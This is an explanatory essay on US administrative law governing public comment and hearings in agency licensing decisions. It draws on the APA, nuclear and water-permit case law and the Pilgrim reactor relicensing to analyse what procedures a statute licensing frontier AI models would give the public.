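# Public hearings and comment in individual licensing decisions, and what a frontier AI licensing statute would have to say

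## Does US law require the public to be heard before an agency grants a license?

In US federal law, a license is an agency's permission to do something a statute otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor, selling a new drug or opening a bank. Congress sets up each licensing scheme in an organic statute, the law that gives an agency its power over a subject, and the agency then decides applications one at a time. The procedure it must follow depends partly on the organic statute and partly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets default procedures for nearly every federal agency.

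People other than the applicant often have a stake in a licensing decision, such as a reactor's neighbors or a drug's patients. If Congress required licenses for frontier AI models (the most capable ones), as some pending bills would, anyone exposed to a model's errors or misuse would also have a stake. The APA lets such people comment on most regulations before they take effect, but gives them no comparable right for most licenses. When an agency must hear the public before granting a license, the duty usually comes from the organic statute, another statute or the agency's own regulations.

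### Rules, orders and licenses

The Administrative Procedure Act treats licensing as adjudication, not rulemaking. Under 5 U.S.C. § 551, a rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing", and adjudication is the process that produces an order. An official who reads a file and signs a permit has therefore adjudicated, even without a judge, opposing parties or a courtroom.

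The APA also defines "license" broadly, to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". Licensing includes renewing, amending or attaching conditions to a license as well as granting one. An agency that loosens a licensee's conditions five years later is therefore adjudicating again, and the APA gives the public no more say in that decision than in the original one.

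Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to take public comment on proposed rules, but it contains nothing about orders. Justice Rehnquist set out its steps in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), a Supreme Court case about reactor regulation. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes written data, views or arguments from interested persons, with or without a chance to speak. After considering what they send, it issues the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Section 553 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs and on grants, benefits and contracts, though courts read those exceptions narrowly (Administrative Conference of the United States, *Administrative Procedure Act* sourcebook).

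The fullest early account of why Congress drew the line there is the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), to which the Supreme Court has given some weight because the Department helped draft the Act. Its opening chapter, *Fundamental Concepts*, lists public participation among the Act's purposes for rule making only. The *Manual* describes rule making as legislative because it concerns the future and depends on policy, whereas adjudication determines past and present rights, often on disputed facts about a particular person. Licensing does not fit neatly into either category. Whether a reactor or an AI model will be safe enough is a question about the future that involves a good deal of policy, but the Act's definition of an order expressly includes licensing, which makes it adjudication.

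An outsider might still argue that a license is a rule, because the definition of a rule includes the "approval" for the future of such things as rates, facilities and services, and the definition of a license also includes an "approval". *Fundamental Concepts* acknowledges the overlap and advises looking at the purposes of the statute and the factors the agency must weigh. It treats setting one utility's future rates as rule making, but radio licenses and pilots' certificates as adjudication. Permission for one developer to release one model looks much more like a radio license, so the argument would probably fail.

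Agencies may generally choose whether to develop policy through rules or case by case, and an order does not become a rule merely because it shapes later decisions, according to *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021). An agency can therefore set the standard for later applicants when it grants the first license under a new scheme, without holding a comment period on that standard.

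### When a hearing is required, and what is left otherwise

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out a demanding procedure, called formal adjudication, for some agency decisions. Under section 554 of Title 5 of the United States Code, the procedure applies where the statute governing a decision requires that decision to be made "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The agency must announce the hearing's time and place, its legal basis, and the matters of fact and law at issue. Parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, normally before an administrative law judge, an official with unusual independence from the agency. The transcript, exhibits and filings form the exclusive record for the decision (section 556), and interested outsiders may not lobby the decision-makers privately on the merits (section 557).

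These rights are of limited help to the public because they belong mainly to parties, which section 551 defines as persons whom the agency has named or admitted, or who have a right to be admitted. Two of the exceptions in section 554 could also matter for AI. They cover decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections" and the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions. An agency that approved models solely on their scores in a fixed set of tests might avoid formal adjudication even if its statute called for a hearing on the record.

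Few licensing statutes use the full trigger phrase, and courts have disagreed about what a statute requires when it refers only to a "hearing." Every adjudication outside section 554 is informal adjudication. Some of it looks much like a trial because another law or a regulation requires that, but much of it does not. *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (Asimow 2023), a study for the Administrative Conference, the federal body that examines agency procedure, lists new drug approvals, bank charters and pipeline approvals among the consequential decisions that agencies make without a legally required evidentiary hearing.

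In these cases, only three short provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) apply. The first, section 555(b), lets an interested person appear before an agency or its responsible employees to present an issue, "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". The Department of Justice's *Section 6--Ancillary Matters* (1947), the Manual's chapter on what is now section 555, says the agency has no duty to announce its plans or invite anyone, and need only let people appear if they ask. A person who never learns of an application therefore cannot ask in time. Those who do ask should, according to the chapter, get to talk to someone who can decide the matter or make a recommendation on it, but they cannot insist on seeing the head of the agency or on repeating themselves.

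Section 555(e) requires an agency to give prompt notice, usually with a brief statement of the grounds, when it denies an interested person's written application, petition or request. The provision does not require an agency to give the public its reasons for granting a license.

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act deals with licenses directly. The agency must decide an application within a reasonable time, with due regard for the rights of interested parties and "adversely affected persons". This wording does not itself entitle neighbors to a hearing, because it applies to proceedings that some other law already requires. The Manual's chapter *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers* confirms that the Act fixes no procedure for licensing unless a statute calls for a decision on the record. The drafters were worried about delay to applicants. An early version would have treated an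 application as granted if the agency neither decided it nor set a hearing within 60 days, but Congress chose to require "reasonable dispatch" instead. The rest of section 558(c) protects licensees by requiring the agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a license, except in cases of willfulness or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

### Why courts cannot fill the gap

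Under *Vermont Yankee*, a court could not order more procedures just because it thought these provisions inadequate for a dangerous technology. The case is a strong precedent on this point because the agency had already done more than the APA required.

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed the Vermont Yankee company to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. When the company applied for an operating license, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected. The licensing hearing excluded the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and disposing of the waste. In November 1972 the Commission began a rulemaking on those effects, which would govern individual licenses. More than 40 individuals and organizations sent written comments, and several groups took part in a two-day hearing in February 1973. The Commission allowed no cross-examination and no discovery, the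 process by which parties compel each other to hand over evidence. A federal appeals court found these procedures inadequate and threw out the rule, and with it the Commission's decision on the license.

The Supreme Court disagreed without a dissent. Rehnquist wrote that agencies may grant more procedure than the APA requires, but courts are generally not free to impose it. If judges could decide after the fact which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial every time. He also did not accept that more procedure automatically produces a better record. The environmental group had argued that courts could ask for more procedure on "Issues of Great Public Import". A 1945 Senate report had said that matters of great import should get more elaborate public procedures, but the Court read that as advice to agencies about their own discretion.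 Courts would give the same answer to an argument that frontier AI is too important for ordinary procedure.

*Vermont Yankee* concerned a rule, but in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. The LTV Corp* (1990) the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to informal adjudication. LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy, had pension plans with almost $2.3 billion in unfunded liabilities. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal pension insurer, had the plans terminated in January 1987 and became responsible for most of the shortfall. LTV then agreed with its union on new benefits that largely made up what the workers had lost. The insurer considered this an abuse of the insurance and also thought that LTV's finances had improved, so in September it restored the old plans, making the company responsible for them again.

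The appeals court held that the insurer should have shown LTV the material behind its decision, let LTV offer contrary evidence, followed ascertainable standards and explained its reasoning under them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the lower court had pointed to no provision in the pension statute or the APA that gave LTV those rights. Section 555 set the minimum procedures for informal adjudication. LTV was the direct target of an order worth billions, and a member of the public who objects to someone else's license has an even weaker claim to such procedures.

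The only real power the two cases leave courts is to set aside a decision as arbitrary or, if the agency's explanation is too thin for them to judge, to send the case back for a better one. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to keep a file and write down its reasons, even when it grants a license, but neither task requires it to consult the public.

The Constitution is the other possible source of procedure. *Vermont Yankee* left room for constitutional claims, and LTV had not raised one. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. A company about to lose a license it already holds has a fairly clear property interest, and a first-time applicant may have one if the statute entitles everyone who qualifies to a license. A person who merely fears what the licensee will do usually has no such interest.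 Harrington and Sheffner trace a related limit to two disputes over Denver property taxes. In 1908 the Supreme Court required a hearing for residents of one district who faced a particular assessment. In 1915 it required none when officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. It distinguished the earlier case as one involving a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds. A risk that an AI model poses to the whole population looks much more like the 1915 case.

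### What a statute can add

Congress can require procedures that courts cannot, and it has four main ways to do so. The weakest is to make the agency publish notice of an application or of its proposed decision. Notice alone does not oblige the agency to hear anyone, but it lets people ask to appear under section 555(b) while the matter is still open.

Written comment goes further, because anyone may send in views during a set period and the agency must consider them. How useful those comments are depends on what the agency publishes beforehand. An outsider can say much more about a model's safety after reading a draft decision with the evidence attached than after reading a one-paragraph announcement. A statute can also require the agency to answer the main comments in writing, which makes them harder for officials to ignore.

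In a legislative-type hearing, people state their views aloud at a public meeting. The Commission's 1973 session on reactor waste was close to this form. Officials could question participants, who could bring lawyers, and the agency made a transcript available, but participants could not cross-examine each other or the agency's experts.

In a trial-type hearing, parties submit evidence, challenge the other side's witnesses and get a decision based on the record they have made. This form of hearing gives participants the most power, but it usually admits the fewest people because each has to qualify as a party.

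An agency may adopt any of these by regulation without waiting for Congress, and it must then follow its own regulation. Asimow thinks such regulations are perhaps the most important source of procedure in practice. The agency can also later repeal the regulation. Section 553 generally exempts rules of agency procedure from notice and comment, so an agency could in many cases withdraw a comment period without inviting comment on the withdrawal.

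### Approving an AI model under a silent statute

Suppose Congress passes a one-sentence statute that bars anyone from releasing a frontier AI model until an agency has approved it as safe. The statute sets no procedure for approval. A developer applies and files a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Agency staff study it for four months, meet the developer several times and approve the model.

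The approval is a license, and therefore an order, so the process that led to it was adjudication. The adjudication was informal because no statute required a decision on the record after a hearing.

| | The developer | An outsider, such as a researcher who found a dangerous flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the application | Needs none | None |
| A chance to speak | May appear, with a lawyer | May ask to see a responsible official, if she hears of the application in time and counts as an "interested person" |
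| The evidence | No general right to see what the staff relied on | No right to the safety case under these provisions; a Freedom of Information Act request may fail if the material is a trade secret |
| Timing | A decision within a reasonable time | No right to a pause while she prepares her objections |
| Reasons | Brief grounds if the agency refuses | Brief grounds if the agency denies her written request, but none under section 555(e) for the approval itself |
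| Later changes | Written notice and a chance to comply before revocation, with exceptions for willfulness and safety | No right to comment on new conditions or a renewal |
| Court | May challenge a refusal | May challenge the approval as arbitrary, if she can show the kind of injury that federal courts require |

It is uncertain whether she counts as an interested person. The Department of Justice defined the term generally as someone whose interests the agency's action will affect, which fits a plant's neighbor more easily than one of several hundred million people facing a diffuse risk.

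If the agency first issued a regulation defining "safe," section 553 would normally let her comment on it. But the agency could instead work out the meaning in its first few approvals. A second sentence in the statute could require the agency to publish each proposed approval and accept comments for 30 days. She could then insist on both steps for every model, and a court could enforce them because the duty would come from Congress.

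## How does the wording of a statute decide what kind of hearing the public gets?

Congress might go further than a comment period and require a hearing before an agency approves an AI model. The kind of hearing would depend on whether the statute's wording triggers formal adjudication, in which the hearing looks much like a trial and the agency must base its decision on the evidence presented there. Otherwise, the "hearing" can be an exchange of letters. Courts have disagreed since the 1970s about which words trigger formal adjudication, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision has reopened the question for new statutes.

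### The trigger in section 554

Under section 554 of Title 5 of the United States Code, the formal hearing rules apply when a statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". They can also apply when the Constitution requires a hearing, but not when an agency offers one only under its own regulations.

The word "opportunity" means that the agency need not hold a hearing unless someone gives a good reason for one. In *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency's refusal to hold a hearing on extending a water permit, because the request had raised no factual issue that mattered to the extension.

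A party who meets these conditions can do more than present evidence. If the agency relies on a fact that is not in evidence, section 556 of the U.S. Code gives the party a chance to show that the fact is wrong. Courts also review the decision more strictly, setting it aside if substantial evidence does not support it, whereas for an informal decision they ask only whether the agency acted arbitrarily.

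Formal hearing requirements are lighter for first-time licenses, however. Section 554 normally bars staff who investigated or prosecuted a case from advising on the decision, but it exempts applications for initial licenses. Agency staff who had spent months reviewing a developer's safety case could therefore help decide the application, even after a formal hearing. Section 556 also lets the agency take evidence in writing in initial licensing cases.

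### Five cases on the word "hearing"

Many statutes say "hearing" or "public hearing" without adding "on the record". One such statute was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Company* (1973). Freight cars had been in short supply for years, and in 1966 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission more power over what railroads pay each other to use them. The statute let the Commission make rules on this "after hearing". In 1969 senators complained that the Commission was holding too many hearings and doing too little. That December it proposed new charges for the whole industry and gave interested persons 60 days to send written statements. Anyone who wanted to speak had to give specific reasons. Two railroads asked to speak, the Commission refused, and a lower court threw out the charges.

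The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Commission's procedure by six votes to two. It held that the words "after hearing" did not trigger the formal rules and did not by themselves give the railroads a right to testify, cross-examine witnesses or argue their case aloud. The written statements counted as the hearing. The case concerned a general rule, however, and Section 553 has its own "on the record" trigger for rules. The Court distinguished general rules from proceedings that resolve disputed facts about particular parties, so the decision did not settle what "hearing" means when an agency considers one company's license.

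Lower courts had to work that out and reached different answers. The federal appeals courts, called circuits, mostly cover separate regions and do not bind one another.

The first of the main licensing cases came from Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a power company planned a nuclear station that would draw cooling water from the Gulf of Maine and return it 39°F warmer. Under the law now known as the Clean Water Act, the company needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an exemption from the usual limits on heat, which was available only "after opportunity for public hearing". EPA's regional office approved the plan, but reversed its decision after holding a trial-type hearing at the request of two environmental groups. The company appealed to the head of the agency, who asked six in-house advisers to review the file. The advisers cited scientific literature that was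 not in the record where the company had supplied too little data on how much heat local species could tolerate, and EPA then granted the exemption.

The groups challenged this in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for them. The court did not require the statute to use the exact words "on the record" and looked at the kind of decision Congress had given the agency. EPA had to find specific facts about one plant's discharge, and experts often dispute such facts sharply. The court therefore presumed that an adjudicatory hearing required by statute and open to judicial review must be on the record, unless the statute says otherwise. It wanted to protect the public as well as applicants, and wrote that without a record the estuary's fate could depend on evidence that no court would see.

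The *Attorney General's Manual* of 1947 had reasoned similarly. People who speak at a hearing on a proposed rule are like witnesses before a legislative committee, which is free to look elsewhere for information. But it would make little sense to hold a hearing on whether to revoke a license and then decide on other evidence.

EPA had to reconsider, either by reaching a new decision without the advisers' additions or by calling the advisers as witnesses and letting the groups question them. EPA also could not take part of the evidence at the public hearing and the rest only in writing. The First Circuit pointed out that if it could, a ten-minute hearing would satisfy the Act. The groups still had no automatic right to cross-examine everyone, because a party had to show that questioning a witness was necessary to bring out the facts.

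The court's treatment of the rest of the Act is less convincing. In another section, Congress required certain hearings to be "of record" and "subject to section 554". An obvious inference is that Congress knew how to ask for formal adjudication and had not done so for permits. The court inferred instead that the words "on the record" could not be decisive, since Congress had also mentioned section 554. That is possible, but it does not explain why the permit sections contain neither phrase.

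The Ninth and Seventh Circuits had required formal hearings for water permits before *Seacoast*, although EPA had not read the Act that way. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Marathon Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977).

Six years later, the Seventh Circuit started from nearly the opposite presumption in a nuclear case. Kerr-McGee had processed thorium, a radioactive metal, at a plant in West Chicago, Illinois. The plant closed in 1973, leaving about five million cubic feet of contaminated waste. In September 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the company's license to let it demolish six buildings and store contaminated material that had earlier been taken off the site as landfill. The city said it had received no notice and sued, and a judge ordered the NRC to notify the city and consider any hearing request.

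Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act entitles "any person whose interest may be affected" to a hearing on request. In *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held that an exchange of written arguments was all the hearing the Act required. The city had wanted a trial-type hearing on a company's license amendment, but the NRC asked it to put its objections in writing and send them to both the agency and the company. The city listed six, and the company denied them all. The NRC then asked the company to respond to the two that made factual claims, and gave the city about a week to answer the company's detailed reply. It rejected the objections and approved the amendment. The court reasoned that when a statute does not say "on the record", Congress must show clearly in some other way that it wants a formal hearing, and it found no such sign in the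 Act or its history. It distinguished its earlier decision on water permits because the Clean Water Act's provision on judicial review mentioned decisions "on the record".

This precedent is a little weaker than it looks. The city had conceded that clear intent was the test, so nobody argued for *Seacoast*'s presumption in its full form. The stakes were also modest, since both sides agreed that the buildings had to come down and only two of the city's objections raised questions of fact. The court did not decide whether a reactor license needs a formal hearing, and said that "hearing" could mean different things in successive sentences of section 189(a).

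One of the NRC's commissioners, dissenting from its order, had warned that the same kind of license could cover a major reprocessing plant. The Seventh Circuit replied that the NRC could still choose to hold formal hearings. It added that the argument that new nuclear technology raises concerns grave enough to make such hearings compulsory "carries more weight with Congress than the courts". People who asked a court to read a formal hearing requirement into a vague AI statute would probably get a similar answer.

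By 1984 there were two competing presumptions. That year the Supreme Court supplied the basis for a different approach in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. It instructed courts to ask whether Congress had clearly settled the question before them and, if not, to accept any reasonable answer from the agency in charge of the statute.

The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1989) applied this to hearings. The ruling matters beyond this case because that court hears many of the challenges to federal agencies. A hazardous waste law gave companies a right to a "public hearing" when EPA ordered them to deal with leaks. For the less severe orders, EPA let a company file documents and speak, but not question witnesses. An EPA lawyer with no earlier connection to the case could preside. Two waste companies objected, relying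 partly on a footnote in which the D.C. Circuit had endorsed *Seacoast*'s presumption.

The court dropped the presumption without adopting the opposite one. It held that "public hearing" was ambiguous and that EPA should resolve the ambiguity, and all the judges of the D.C. Circuit approved this part of the opinion. EPA still needed good reasons for its interpretation. The court rejected EPA's claim that it had to act fast, because Congress had been worried about a different kind of delay. It accepted that most of these disputes would depend on technical data and policy, so watching a witness under questioning would add little. But the court also suggested that an agency might not be allowed to use informal procedures if the statute said "hearing on the record".

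In 2000, after a presidential directive to streamline regulation, EPA used the same freedom to eliminate formal hearings for water permits. The change affected the owner of Brayton Point, a power station in Somerset, Massachusetts, which had applied in 1998 to renew its permit and its exemption for warm water. EPA rejected the exemption in 2003 and later refused a formal hearing. This time the applicant wanted something like a trial, and it had a strong precedent because the court in *Seacoast* had interpreted the same words in the same sections of the Act.

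The company still lost in the First Circuit's *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). By then the Supreme Court had held in *Brand X* that a court's earlier reading of a statute overrides an agency's later one only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. The *Seacoast* court had relied on a presumption because Congress's intent was unclear, so its reading had to yield to EPA's new one. The judges said they did not mean to disparage *Seacoast*'s reasoning. They also had little need to test EPA's reading, since the company had conceded that it was reasonable.

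The company argued that *Seacoast* had really interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). This could have won the case, because courts do not defer to one agency's reading of a law that governs nearly all agencies. The First Circuit answered that the words at issue, "public hearing", were in the Clean Water Act. They were, but the dispute over their meaning was about whether section 554 of the APA applied. *Chevron and Hearing Rights* (Jordan 2009) criticized courts for extending *Chevron* to the section 554 trigger without a thorough analysis. Deference is also awkward here because the agency has a stake in the answer, since formal hearings cost it money and limit what it can do.

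*Dominion* did not end the disagreement between circuits. It formally overruled *Seacoast*, but *Marathon Oil* is still formally in effect in the Ninth Circuit, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice*, an update to a casebook. On paper, the same words in the Clean Water Act have therefore required a trial-type hearing in California and much less in Massachusetts.

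When a statute says only "hearing", a judge can start by presuming that Congress wanted a formal one, as in *Seacoast*, by presuming that it did not, as in *West Chicago*, or by deferring to the agency, as in *Chemical Waste* and *Dominion*.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they need not accept it just because the statute is ambiguous. The decision removed the legal basis for deferring to agencies on what "hearing" means, although the case was about who pays for observers on fishing boats and did not mention hearings.

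The outcomes of the older cases will probably survive. The Court said that decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* keep the normal force of precedent, and that a court's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule them. EPA's informal hearings on water permits and waste orders should therefore be fairly safe in the circuits that approved them.

A new AI licensing statute would have no such protection. No court would have ruled on its hearing provision, and an agency that chose informal hearings could not rely on *Chemical Waste* alone for the power to choose. A judge would have to find the best reading of "hearing", and there are respectable arguments for both the formal and informal readings.

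The case for formality starts with *Dominion*, which set *Seacoast* aside out of deference and did not find fault with its reasoning. With deference gone, judges may find that reasoning persuasive again. *Loper Bright* also gave particular respect to executive branch interpretations issued around the time a statute passed and followed consistently since, and the *Manual* appeared only a year after the APA.

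The case for informality rests mainly on the text. Section 554 says "on the record", and those words add little if "hearing" alone has the same effect. *Seacoast* answered that the requirement exists to exclude matters such as loan programs, which traditionally involve no hearing at all, but the word "hearing" would have excluded those by itself. Congress has also had decades to notice that courts disagree, and a drafter who wants a formal hearing can add "on the record".

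The informal reading seems somewhat more likely to win, especially with judges who give most weight to text, but this isn't a safe prediction, and each side would have reason to litigate. If the agency held an informal hearing and a court found that the statute required a formal one, the court could send the license back to the agency after the developer had already released the model.

Congress can still let an agency choose the kind of hearing if the statute says so. *Loper Bright* accepted that some statutes delegate discretion, and under those statutes a court checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set. A clause requiring a hearing "under procedures the agency prescribes" would probably have this effect. It would avoid the argument about section 554, but the public would depend on the agency's goodwill for anything more than a minimal hearing.

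### Two hearing provisions in one Act

The Atomic Energy Act contains both kinds of wording. Section 189(a) dates from 1954, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review* list four later laws that amended it. The first, in 1957, required a hearing for some reactor applications even if nobody asked for one, but did not specify what kind.

For years the Act's wording hardly mattered, because the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, offered formal hearings on request in all licensing cases. Its 1956 regulations provided for these hearings without specifying whether the Act required them. In 1961, staff of a congressional committee complained that the agency was holding more hearings, and more formal ones, than the law required. In 1999 the NRC's general counsel concluded that even reactor hearings did not have to be on the record, and in 2004 the agency made its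 procedures less formal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a rule proposed in March, describes how the agency's interpretation of the Atomic Energy Act changed. The agency once believed that the Act required formal hearings in every case. The "prevailing view" now is that informal hearings are enough, except for plants that enrich uranium. The basic promise of "a hearing" in section 189(a) had not changed. People living near reactors had received trial-type hearings largely because of the agency's own interpretation, which it was able to revise. After *Loper Bright*, a court need not accept the new interpretation, and might give it less weight because the agency once held the opposite one.

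Uranium enrichment is an exception because section 193, which Congress added in 1990, requires the NRC to hold a single adjudicatory hearing "on the record" and to finish it before licensing a plant. The NRC has not tried to read this wording as allowing an informal hearing.

Section 189(a) lacks the phrase, which suggests that it requires something less than a formal hearing. But Congress wrote section 193 some 36 years later, so that section is better evidence of how to ask for a formal hearing today than of what Congress wanted in 1954. Leaving the phrase out of an AI statute would be stronger evidence that a formal hearing wasn't required, since the drafters would have known both models.

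The Act expressly delegates the choice of hearing procedures in at least one case. Before a reactor with a combined construction and operating license starts up, there may be a hearing on whether the builder has met the license's criteria. A 1992 amendment to section 189(a) lets the NRC choose formal or informal procedures for that hearing and requires it to give reasons for its choice.

### What different phrases are likely to produce

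These are predictions for a new federal licensing statute. Its other provisions, such as one on judicial review, could change the result.

| Wording | Procedure it would probably produce | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about hearings or comment | Informal adjudication with no hearing | The APA does not itself require one |
| "after notice and opportunity for public comment" | Written comments, with no right to speak | The statute asks for comment only |
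| "after hearing", for a rule that sets licensing standards | Written statements may be enough | The U.S. Supreme Court in *Florida East Coast* |
| "a hearing upon the request of any person whose interest may be affected" | A hearing for people who qualify, possibly all on paper | The Seventh Circuit in *West Chicago*; other courts could disagree |
| "after opportunity for public hearing", for a license | Uncertain, with an informal hearing somewhat more likely | *Seacoast* and *Dominion* reached opposite results, and *Loper Bright* removed the deference behind the second |
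| "a hearing under procedures the agency prescribes" | Whatever the agency reasonably chooses | Congress has delegated the choice |
| "an informal public hearing, to which section 554 does not apply" | Statements from the public, without a trial-type hearing | Even *Seacoast*'s presumption gives way to clear words |
| "an adjudicatory hearing on the record" | Formal adjudication | Section 193 and the NRC's reading of it |
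| "determined on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | Formal adjudication, if someone raises a factual issue that matters | The words of section 554 itself |
| "a hearing on the record, subject to section 554 of title 5" | Formal adjudication, with almost no room for dispute | The statute names the procedure, as one part of the Clean Water Act does |

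## How can the public contest a reactor license under section 189(a)?

Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act lets some outsiders do more than comment. Its text in the U.S. Code requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a hearing when an affected person asks for one and to admit that person as a party. The right covers granting, suspending, revoking or amending a license, and transferring control of one. A party can submit evidence, answer the applicant's evidence and take the NRC to court after losing.

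To get a hearing, a challenger has to file on time, show an interest and raise at least one admissible contention, which is a specific and supported objection to the application. The NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year, according to Gayed's *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026), an investment newsletter's account of the agency's latest hearing rule. The agency expects to grant requests in about 60% of them, and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

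### One challenge, from notice to court

The case of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, went through almost every stage of the process. Its owner, Entergy, applied in January 2006 to run the reactor for 20 years beyond June 2012, when its license would expire. The NRC has since shortened many of the deadlines that applied then.

NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register inviting hearing requests. Pilgrim's notice appeared on March 27, 2006, and people had 60 days to file requests. Pilgrim Watch, a local citizens' group, and the Massachusetts attorney general both filed in the last days of that period. Mary Lampert, a resident of a neighboring town who was not a lawyer, represented the group for much of the case.

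A challenger must next show standing, under a test the NRC takes mostly from the federal courts. The challenger must face a real injury that the license would cause and the agency could prevent. The injury must also be of a kind that the Atomic Energy Act or environmental law is meant to prevent. For new reactors and renewals, the NRC presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, and a group can rely on a member who lives that close. A state, local government or tribe need not prove standing if the plant is within its boundaries.

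Section 189(a) contains none of these details. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), the D.C. Circuit let the agency define an affected interest more narrowly than courts define standing, and deny a hearing to a waste company that objected to its competitors' licenses. The decision relied on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since ended, so a new agency could not count on the same freedom. The 50-mile presumption would not help an AI agency, because exposure to a model does not depend on distance.

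Most of the fighting is over contentions. The NRC's hearing regulations, which the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* applies to all contested cases under the Act, set six tests in section 2.309(f)(1). The challenger must:

- state a specific issue of law or fact
- briefly explain the basis for it
- stay within the scope of the proceeding
- show that the issue matters to a finding the NRC has to make
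- give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by pointing to the disputed parts of the application or to what it omits

A contention must pass every test to be admitted. The applicant and the NRC staff can file answers opposing it, and the challenger gets one reply. A Licensing Board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts who are independent of the staff reviewing the application, then rules on whether to admit the contention. The board does not decide who is right at this stage, but to meet the fifth and sixth tests, a challenger needs a good part of the case ready within weeks of the notice.

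Pilgrim Watch filed five contentions and the attorney general filed one. On October 16, 2006, the board admitted two, both from Pilgrim Watch. One was about how Entergy would detect leaks in aging buried pipes and tanks. The other disputed the estimates of severe accident damage that Entergy had used to work out which safety improvements were worth their cost.

The attorney general's contention was about a fire in the plant's spent fuel pool. The board rejected it because NRC regulations already covered the environmental effects of such pools for all plants, and a challenger cannot normally attack a regulation in a hearing on one license. Massachusetts instead had to ask the NRC to change the regulation. The agency still relies heavily on generic findings like these. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its use of a generic analysis of severe accidents in license renewals, as Patel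 reported in *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (2026).

Once a board admits a contention, the parties exchange relevant documents and file written testimony. The judges ask most of the questions at the hearing, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. A party can ask the board to dismiss a contention without a hearing if no real dispute about the facts remains. Entergy did this with the contention about accident estimates and won in October 2007. The board held a hearing in Plymouth on the pipes in April 2008 and ruled for Entergy that October.

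The losing side can ask the NRC's commissioners to review a board's decision. In March 2010 the commissioners revived part of the contention about accident estimates, so the board held a second hearing on March 9, 2011. Two days later, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, whose oldest reactors were similar in design to Pilgrim's. In July the board ruled for Entergy again on the revived contention. Pilgrim Watch and Massachusetts also filed new contentions about the Fukushima accident. Because the board had closed the record, they had to show that the new information would probably have changed the result, and the board found that they had not.

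The NRC renewed the license on May 29, 2012, more than six years after Entergy applied. The First Circuit rejected Massachusetts's appeal in 2013. The plant could keep running during the long proceeding because, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an old license stays in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application. The owner of a new reactor has no such protection and may be paying interest on a finished plant that it cannot run.

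Only a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding can challenge the final decision in a federal appeals court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Texas and a landowning company could not challenge a license to store spent fuel because neither had become a party. Texas had only commented on the draft environmental review, and the NRC had refused the company's request to intervene.

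### How much the NRC may leave out

Section 189(a) does not list the issues a hearing must cover, but the D.C. Circuit set a minimum in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require a rehearsal of the local emergency plan before a reactor could run at full power. The rehearsals usually took place shortly before a plant was due to open, so a hearing on the results could delay the opening. In 1982 the NRC therefore decided that licensing hearings need not consider the results.

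The court struck this down. The NRC relied on rehearsal results in deciding whether to license a plant, and the court held that a hearing must cover every issue material to that decision that a party properly raises. The agency argued that people could ask it to reopen the record if a rehearsal went badly. The court rejected this as a substitute because a request to reopen must meet a higher standard and the agency has more room to refuse it. The court still allowed the NRC to limit the hearing to fundamental flaws in the emergency plan.

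An AI agency under a similar statute would have the same difficulty with safety tests that a developer finished just before release. If the agency relied on the results, it could not keep them out of the hearing.

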